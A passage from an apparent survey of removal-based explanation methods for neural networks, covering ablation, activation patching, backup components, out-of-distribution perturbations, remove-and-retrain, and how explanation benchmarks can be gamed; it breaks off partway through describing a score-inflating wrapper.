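Shapley values always add up to the full effect, but they are the same for the three redundant words as for the three independent ones. Someone who saw only the values could not tell whether deleting "superb" would change the prediction.

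A simple measure of the interaction between two words is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. It is positive for redundant words, negative for words that affect the prediction only together, and zero for independent words. But when three words are redundant, the measure is zero for every pair, because the third word preserves the prediction, which changes only when all three are removed.

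*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces removal tests to the counterfactual theory of causation, associated with David Hume and David Lewis, under which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. This test misses causes when several are each sufficient for the outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to count something as a cause if it is a necessary member of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. "Superb" counts as a cause under this definition because it is sufficient by itself.

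The same paper distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting. In its example, Alice has bad credit, but a lender refuses her a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If she were a man, the lender would check her credit and still refuse. A removal test would therefore give her gender no importance, although it was the reason for the refusal. The role of gender appears only if one changes it while holding the result of the credit check fixed, which requires access to a step between the input and the decision.

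### Removing parts of the network

Researchers who study the inside of language models have that access. A language model has many layers, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes the logits. Ablation replaces one component's output with zeros, with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or with its output on a different input (resample ablation).

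Activation patching usually works in the other direction, by restoring a component. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but give one component its saved output from the clean run.

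If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for that answer. One can measure the effect as the rise in the probability of "Paris" or as the share of the logit difference that returns:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A value of 1 means that restoring the component brought back the whole difference.

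Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because probability can miss components that lower the right answer's score. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues had already found two attention heads that lower the score of the right name, "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the probability of "Mary" as the answer averaged only 0.03, so restoring either head could lower it by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected only if the probability fell by about 0.027 or more. One of the two heads produced a fall of 0.022 and was missed, while the logit difference identified both. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability was 0.0005, and they could detect neither head from it.

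Restoring parts instead of removing them also makes redundant ones look important. If a review has lost all three praising words, putting back any one of them recovers the full 0.30. But restoring one part at a time can miss parts that only work together, since putting back "five" without "stars" recovers nothing. Something like this may have happened in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, where restoring several neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may perform a computation together that none performs alone, though restoring them all also keeps corrupted information from passing through them.

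Ablation gives the reverse pattern when components depend on one another. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for components that make a model state high confidence, on a scale from 0 to 99, in wrong answers. They measured the gap between the logits for high and low numbers. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the effects of ablating ten components separately added up to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered the gap by only 8.5.

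In Llama-3.2-3B, a gradient-based method ranked several early MLPs among the top ten, but Zhao and colleagues found no effect when they ablated these MLPs one at a time. They conclude that the MLPs only relay the signal. Ablating each one alone would also have no effect if other components could compensate for its loss. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections removed 74 to 79% of the gap across both models, which leaves limited room for a backup outside the circuit (the set of components responsible for the behaviour), but the early MLPs could still back one another up.

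A component can also affect another component without affecting the answer. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would have lived without the boulder anyway. In Pythia 70M, a very small language model, earlier researchers had found an internal feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing leading to it. They had kept only components that affected the final answer. Mueller measured effects on the feature itself and found a chain running from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number lists and then to detectors of increasing sequences.

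### Components that compensate

Something like the hiker's ducking happens in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they use.

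Later layers compensated in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less once the answer's support had weakened. At the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that contributed 2 to the logit would then seem to contribute 0.6. If the answer had started with a lead of 6, the confidence would fall by only 0.002, so compensation and saturation together would almost completely hide the layer's contribution. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation.

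Wang and colleagues suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The Chinchilla model also has backups but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't switch on at all. In their account, some components oppose the main signal all the time, and removing the signal removes the opposition. To test this, they had four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the signal in those neurons gradually, from its normal level (λ = 1) through none (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured what each later component contributed to the original answer. A backup that switches on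 should stay flat and then rise. A constant opponent should follow a straight line:

contribution(λ) = own + γλ, with γ below zero

Here "own" means the part that does not depend on the signal. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three levels of the signal predicted the contributions at two levels in between, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit just as well. They chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the network as a whole.

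The dispute affects what a small ablation effect means. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the small effect is the component's real net effect in the intact model, where a large contribution and a large opposing effect nearly cancel. If instead a backup switches on after the ablation, the intact model depended on the component, and the ablated model reaches its answer by another route.

Later layers do oppose earlier ones in ordinary use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the layer before it wrote. The effect developed during training and grew stronger when they increased the earlier layer's output. It was absent from GPT-2, where researchers have studied backups most closely, so it cannot explain the backups found there.

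Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences about John and Mary. Three heads do most of the work of copying the right name. Ablating all three changed the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Ablating the three together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together. Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in any score that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their own score for a component u compares its importance before and after removing a set S of main components:

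backup score of u = effect of removing u once S has gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

The method scored 0.941 at separating the eight backups from the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly reports that compensation in an image model depended on what the missing block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

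Gong and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute over mechanism, because a constant opponent also becomes more helpful when the signal disappears. In the same GPT-2 circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test behaved like constant opponents.

### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking how much of the logit difference remains. A score of 100% means the circuit alone matches the whole model. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the sentences about John and Mary originally scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. They ablated connections instead of whole components, used outputs from other prompts instead of averages, or ablated at every word position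 instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts also gave much higher results than calculating one percentage from the average logit differences.

This sensitivity arises partly because different ablations remove different information. Replacing a component's output with zeros erases everything it supplies, while using an average or resampling the output from a similar prompt keeps whatever the prompts have in common. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny transformers whose exact program is known. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three automatic methods had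 seemed to fail to recover the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the same kind of ablation the methods used.

They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the question. Ablating with zeros includes the mechanism that makes GPT-2 produce a name at all, while ablating with averages tests only how it selects the right name. This explains some of the disagreement, but not the wide variation between individual prompts under a single method.

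### Removing groups and averaging

Defenders of removal tests can reply that most of these failures come from removing one thing at a time. Removing all three praising words together reveals their effect, Shapley values give each word a share of it, and Gong and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the main heads first. The reply is sound, but it assumes that someone knows which groups to remove or has enough compute to try many.

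The number of groups grows quickly. A sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million possible subsets. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form 487,344 triples. Even a search through every triple would not remove the three main heads together with their eight backups. Gong and colleagues' method avoids the search and needs only two runs of the model per candidate, but the user has to supply the main heads. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset, so researchers usually sample subsets at random, which makes the computation manageable but the result approximate.

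Averaging also depends on what replaces the absent features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling them in with reference values and averaging over inputs that share the remaining features. The two choices give different Shapley values unless the features are statistically independent. Many of the partial inputs will also be unlike anything in the model's training data.

A more basic objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

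- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one.

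Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of a loan, and decides by looking only at the attribution for income. Let sensitivity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer for models in which it raises the chance, and specificity the same for models in which it lowers it. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the model would do as well, with 0.5 for each. The proof requires features that can vary continuously, some baseline inputs away from the real one, and a class of models, such as neural networks, flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces.

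In a model with one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average output on the baseline, whether f is rising or falling near x. The general proof likewise holds the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function further away until the attribution takes any desired value.

The theorem concerns small changes to a feature, so it doesn't cover words that are either present or absent, and it doesn't show that a third each is the wrong way to divide credit between redundant words. But the table above shows a similar problem for words, since deleting a word with a Shapley value of 0.10 can matter or make no difference. The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out scores because they need not add up to the total. Each score accurately describes the effect of one particular removal but gives no information about groups.

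A worst-case theorem might have little bearing on networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature's value would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

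Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the path from the baseline to the input, and the sum of the attributions was then far from the change in the model's output. Holding the choice fixed reduced the error substantially.

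*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features, which carry overlapping information, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features, so it applies even when no single model contains a backup.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model enough times to find out. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. For one feature, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five runs at random values. For ten features together, a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs, and the required number grows exponentially with the number of features.

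## Inputs with words removed are unlike anything the model was trained on

The altered text or image used to compute a removal score is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Few people write "Dull plot, acting", and nobody puts a mask symbol in a film review. The model may respond to how strange the text is as well as to the missing word.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that did not show the tumour, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy". Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy" on other scans too. A removal test would treat the blacked-out patches as evidence for a tumour, which they probably were not.

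In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the necessary information. Hooker and colleagues concluded that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from the lost information or from the change in the kind of input (distribution shift).

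### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem, but they reject this reason. They argue that if a trained model's confidence falls when someone replaces part of an input, the replacement is clearly the cause. A model trained on inputs of that kind might have answered differently, but it would be a different model.

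They offer another argument in place of the old one:

1. People expect a feature attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against an answer.
2. An explanation meets this expectation only if it depends on what the model learned from data. It should not depend on the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples, or on assumptions built into the network's design.
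3. A removal score uses the model's prediction on an altered input. If the training data contained nothing similar, the model had no data to learn that prediction from, so the seed and the design have a large influence on it.
4. The explanation therefore carries information of a different kind from what people expect.

Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation would also be socially misaligned if people thought it was the information behind a decision, when someone had picked that information out after the decision was made. The argument applies equally to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because they use the same predictions.

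Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its answer for "superb", one replaces the word with the mask symbol and compares:

importance of "superb" = f(positive | superb) − f(positive | mask)

The second term is the same for every word in the dictionary, and the model could not have learned it from any dictionary entry. Suppose two copies of the model, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If one copy happens to give the mask symbol 0.50 and the other 0.90, the importance of "superb" is 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the other, though both learned the same thing about the word.

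BERT's earlier, general training does include the mask symbol, since the model learns to fill in missing words. But Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that this training usually masks only 12 or 15% of a text, while removal tests mask up to 100%. They also expect later training on a task without the symbol to undo much of what the model learned about it.

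The weakest premise is the one about people's expectations, because Hase and colleagues don't test it. They imagine a typical person who has heard that the method finds the features that are "important" to a decision, and they accept that expectations vary. Leave-one-out gives a correct answer to an engineer who only wants to know what this particular model does when a word is removed, even if the seed influenced that behavior. The seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs, so the problem is one of degree. They leave it to later research to measure how strongly the seed affects explanations.

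Their reply to Hooker and colleagues also seems too quick. Replacing a word both removes it and puts something unfamiliar in its place, and one can ask which of these lowered the model's confidence without imagining a different model. In the brain scan, the tumour remained visible, so the black patches themselves probably lowered the confidence. The older worry is therefore still reasonable, even for a single trained model.

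### Five replacement rules

If the replacement for a removed word can do damage by itself, the choice of replacement matters. Hase and colleagues compared five rules for replacing removed words on SNLI and on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, and removed a random 20, 50 or 80% of the words. Because the words were chosen at random under every rule, they attributed differences in accuracy to the rules, and they took higher accuracy to mean that the altered texts were closer to what the model was trained on.

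| Rule | What happens to a removed word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The word stays in place, but the network's attention ignores it | One of the two best |
| Mask symbol | A special symbol takes its place | One of the two best |
| Deletion | The remaining words close up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding | Up to 10.45 points below the mask symbol (BERT, SST-2) |
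| Marginalisation | A language model fills the gap in several ways, and the predictions are averaged | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

Marginalisation did worst, which is surprising because it is the only rule that produces ordinary words. This may be partly because Hase and colleagues altered each text only once for marginalisation, which was too slow to repeat. For the other four rules, they altered each text in ten random ways and took the majority prediction, which tends to raise accuracy. Plausible substitutes can also add new evidence. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "boring", the text looks natural but now supports the opposite answer. Accuracy is therefore an imperfect measure of how strange the altered texts are to the model.

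Some researchers still prefer natural text. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps without changing any other words. They tell it to preserve the classifier's answer in half of the 20 altered texts and to push the classifier towards a different answer in the other half. A simple model fitted to the results then gives each word a weight. On SST-2, these weights scored 0.681 at separating the words people had marked as evidence from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated Gradients scored 0.665.

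That comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Replacing "terrible" with "great" also shows the effect of reversing a word, not of removing it. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that text written by a language model may contain hidden patterns that other language models respond to, for example by preferring their own style.

### Training on texts with words missing

Hase and colleagues' main remedy, counterfactual training, makes altered texts familiar to the model by including them in its training. Each text in a training batch appears twice, once intact and once with only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its words, and both versions have the same label. Ideally the shortened texts would come from real explanations, but producing those during training could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model.

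BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. But scores for explanations often got worse. The table shows the results for explanations made with LIME.

| Dataset | Accuracy on intact texts | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
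|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 → 85.1% | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 74.2 → 73.8% | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.02 → −0.02 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 58.8 → 57.4% | 0.48 → 0.34 | −0.16 → −0.15 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 89.7 → 89.7% | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 69.0 → 67.8% | 0.40 → 0.29 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 → 92.4% | 0.52 → 0.46 | 0.02 → 0.06 |

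Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, while sufficiency changed noticeably only on SNLI and, to a lesser extent, on BoolQ and SST-2. Other ways of choosing the words gave similar results. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best word set found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

Explanations can score worse because the model handles shortened text better. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 in its answer, and the words left after a removal justify a confidence of 0.60. If the strange text confuses the model and its confidence drops to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, but only half of that reflects lost evidence. A model that handles the shortened text properly has a comprehensiveness of 0.30, which is lower but more accurate. Sufficiency can also improve artificially when a strange fragment happens to make the model nearly certain. Hase and colleagues suggest that high scores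 are easier to get on unfamiliar inputs because it is easier to find words whose removal sends the confidence to 0 or 1. They say it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary model because it is "more easily explained".

But the scores may also be lower because a model trained on fragments learns to use more of the redundant evidence in a text, so losing any one part matters less. Comprehensiveness would then fall because the model works differently, not because a measurement error was removed. We can't tell from the scores alone which cause is responsible. Either way, the argument is about one method applied to two models, so it gives no reason to treat a low score as a good sign when one method scores worse than another on the same model.

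Counterfactual training also makes texts familiar to a model only if they resemble the ones used in training. Hase and colleagues removed words at random during training, whereas an explanation removes particular words. When they used real explanations in the last round of training, the scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary models, which suggested to them that the models trained this way were less robust.

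Madsen and colleagues extended the idea and added a check. During training, they masked between 0 and 100% of the words in half of each batch. They then recorded the network's internal values on randomly masked texts that it had not trained on, and tested statistically whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual values. The test can show that a text is out-of-distribution, but passing it doesn't prove that the text is in-distribution. On 16 datasets, they found that explanations made by masking words were generally more faithful in models trained this way than gradient-based ones.

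Where retraining is too expensive, a correction to the outputs may help. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model alone and transform its logits z:

corrected logits = Wz + b

W and b are fitted so that the corrected prediction on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the intact one. Unlike the temperatures in ReCalX, this transformation can change which answer ranks first, so it can undo a general drift towards "healthy". In tests on medical images, exam questions and patient data, it often reduced the drift more than retraining did. LIME and SHAP explanations of brain scans also got better sufficiency scores. This is weak evidence that the explanations improved, because sufficiency measures how well partial inputs reproduce the original prediction, which is what the correction is fitted to make them do.

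### Should a model be confident about a fragment?

Feng and colleagues had earlier trained models to do nearly the opposite. They applied input reduction to every training example and collected the shortest texts on which the model kept its answer. They then fine-tuned the model to maximise

(sum of log f(y | x) over intact examples) + λ × (sum of H over reduced examples)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally probable, and the small constant λ weights the second part. The model thus learns to answer intact examples correctly and to spread its probability as evenly as possible across the answers for reduced ones.

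Afterwards they ran input reduction again and repeated the experiments with crowd workers.

| Task | Words left | Human accuracy on reduced texts | Chose the reduced version over a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
| SNLI, hypothesis follows | 1.50 → 2.20 (all SNLI) | 27.66 → 32.37 | 42.31 → 50.62 |
| SNLI, neither | | 52.66 → 50.50 | 50.64 → 58.94 |
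| SNLI, contradiction | | 60.60 → 63.90 | 49.87 → 56.92 |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

The models' accuracy on intact examples hardly changed. The question about Tesla and Astor's money now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the confidence on the reduced question was 0.52 instead of 0.91. People may have done better partly because the new fragments were longer. The last column controls for this, because the random versions always had the same length as the reduced ones. It shows a clear improvement on SQuAD and SNLI and almost none on VQA. People were still much less accurate than on the original texts.

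When Feng and colleagues instead trained models on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths, the fragments left by input reduction did not get longer. Getting longer fragments therefore required training on the particular ones that had made the models overconfident, not just on any short texts.

The two remedies seem to contradict each other, since one rewards a confident answer to a fragment and the other penalises it. In theory, counterfactual training does not demand blind confidence. Many training texts can leave the same fragment, and they may have different labels. The confidence that minimises the training error is

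f(y | fragment) = share of the texts leaving that fragment that have label y

If 70% of the film reviews that are reduced to "plot acting" when words are removed are positive, the best confidence in "positive" is 0.70. If the fragment gives no evidence about the label, the best confidence is the share of positive reviews in the whole dataset. Hase and colleagues give essentially this answer to the objection that removing words ought to change the label. In practice, a model has limited data and may not learn these proportions well.

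The remedies differ most when a fragment contains a pattern that people don't recognise. Suppose 60% of the SNLI hypotheses that shrink to "dancing" are contradictions. Counterfactual training trains the model towards a confidence of 0.60 in "contradiction", while entropy fine-tuning trains it towards a third for each answer. 0.60 is correct for the dataset, but a third may be more sensible outside it if the pattern exists only because of how people wrote the hypotheses.

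Counterfactual training is better suited to grading explanations than entropy fine-tuning, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency make sense only if the model's confidence on a fragment reflects the evidence that is left. Entropy fine-tuning teaches a model to be unsure about fragments, so the model may lose confidence because a text looks shortened, even if the missing word was irrelevant. Entropy fine-tuning is more appropriate when a system may actually receive fragments as inputs and a confident answer could do harm, such as when a question is missing necessary facts.

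No experiment compares the two on the same inputs. Feng and colleagues shortened the questions in SQuAD and VQA, whereas Hase and colleagues never removed words from a question, because the question determines how the model should read the passage. Extending counterfactual training to questions could make the problem worse, because it would reward the model for answering "Colorado Springs experiments" to the question "did". The model would learn this easily when the passage has only one likely answer.

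### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, remove-and-retrain, usually known as ROAR:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
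4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

Removing the parts of an image that a good ranking places highest should take away useful information and lower accuracy more than following a random ranking does. Since the new networks are trained on damaged images, such images now resemble their training data.

Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, useless ones first. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, so an ordinary removal test would have given a completely wrong ranking a good score. When they retrained the model after removing features, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

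On three large image collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which both combine many noisy copies of a heat map, did much better.

The retrained network is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that its accuracy is still evidence about the original network. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't, either those pixels were not useful to the original network or other pixels carry the same information.

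The second case is a serious problem because a correct explanation can get a bad grade. Suppose a network relies entirely on a bird's beak, and an explanation correctly marks the beak. A new network trained on birds without beaks can learn to use the feathers instead, so its accuracy stays high. The first case isn't certain either, because the original network may have used other features, as in Decker and colleagues' retraining test. ROAR thus measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which is only indirectly related to how a particular network reached its answer. EVAL-X has the same problem, since its judge is a separate model trained on partial inputs. ROAR also grades thousands of explanations together, so it can't judge a single one.

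In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) applied ROAR to text and tried to correct for redundancy. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", from which a retrained model can still infer the sentiment. Their Recursive ROAR recomputes the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining. With "great" gone, a faithful method should now rank "liked" as important, so the next round masks it. On the artificial data with 16 features, this gave the same result as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did not. On real texts, no method was consistently best, and faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. But each round moves further from the original model, because the new scores explain a model retrained without the removed words.

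Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic fault in ROAR. They blurred finished heat maps without using the image or the network again. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another kind of smoothing improved it in 74.

They explain this partly by the shape of the removed area. On photographs of birds, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy after a random 50% of the pixels were removed, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered gaps destroy little information, while a large hole may cover the whole bird. Using a blurred heat map to choose which pixels to remove produces larger connected holes.

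A small example in their proof shows that heat maps can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. Each image has two pixels with random colours, and the first pixel's colour is the label. The heat map marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others. Replacing all these heat maps with one that marks the first pixel improves the ROAR score, because removing that pixel always destroys the label. But the heat map is now the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them.

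### Language models and the amount of text that remains

ROAR is rarely practical for large language models. Retraining one for every setting would be far too expensive, and outsiders can't retrain a model they can use only through a company's interface. Counterfactual training has the same problem. Sridhar and colleagues' correction avoids retraining but needs the logits, which companies don't always provide.

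It is also less clear which texts are out-of-distribution for these models. Their training data probably includes many incomplete sentences, so a text with a missing word may differ less from that data than from a small classifier's training data. But Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can be sensitive to spacing, capital letters and punctuation, and that even removing a comma can change an answer. Unnatural text can also lead a model to refuse to answer. The probability of the original answer would then fall sharply, whether or not the removed words had supported it.

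Recent work has therefore focused on making comparisons fair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which earlier researchers designed to make altered inputs less unnatural. The soft sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, which is between 0 and 1, rather than keeping a fixed set of top words. The soft comprehensiveness test removes each word with that probability. Both tests replace the embeddings of removed words with zeros, then compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the change. Higher scores are better on both tests, whereas lower scores are better on ordinary sufficiency.

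Soft sufficiency is flawed because a method that gives words higher scores overall keeps more of them. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, while DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient got 0.087 to 0.089. The random explanation looked better only because the model received about four times as much of the review.

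The correction raises every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

average of sᵢ^α = π

Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04. Their average is 0.325, so the test would keep about a third of the words. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.5. The words are still ranked in the same order, but the test now keeps half of them, the same share it keeps for every other method with that target. The evaluation repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combines the results.

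With this control, random scores had the lowest average on soft sufficiency in both models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but on soft comprehensiveness they beat at least two of the real methods in each model. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. Either the methods rank the most important words badly, or the models need a lot of context before those words have any effect.

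*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) addresses a related problem in tests of explanations that language models write themselves. Earlier studies controlled the strength of an alteration only indirectly, for example by counting how many steps of the written reasoning they changed. Such a count can't be used to compare the strength of different kinds of alteration, so the paper proposes a general measure.

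The soft tests keep the same amount of text, but that doesn't make the text familiar to the model. They still replace embeddings with zeros, which was one of the weaker rules in Hase and colleagues' comparison. The 2026 evaluation notes that such inputs may differ from natural text, and its results on BoolQ suggest that they do. Soft comprehensiveness divides the effect of removing some words by the effect of removing all of them, so one would expect a value below 1. In one of the two models, every method averaged more than 1.5, which means that removing part of the input typically changed the prediction more than removing all of it.

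## High scores without better explanations

Developers of explanation methods compare their work by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so they have a reason to push these scores up. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the scores almost to their limit without changing the explanations.

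### A wrapper around the model

Their method works because altered texts are easy to recognise. A review with a tenth of its words missing looks different from a complete one, and so does a review reduced to a tenth of its words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a model and an explanation method, and collect every training text in three versions: complete, the marked words alone, and the text without the marked words.
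2. Train a second model, the detector, to tell the versions apart. For the altered versions it also learns to recognise which answer the original model gave on the complete text.
3. When the detector classifies an input as complete, pass on the original model's probabilities.
4. When it finds only the marked words, output a confidence of 1 in the original answer. When it finds the text without them, output 0.

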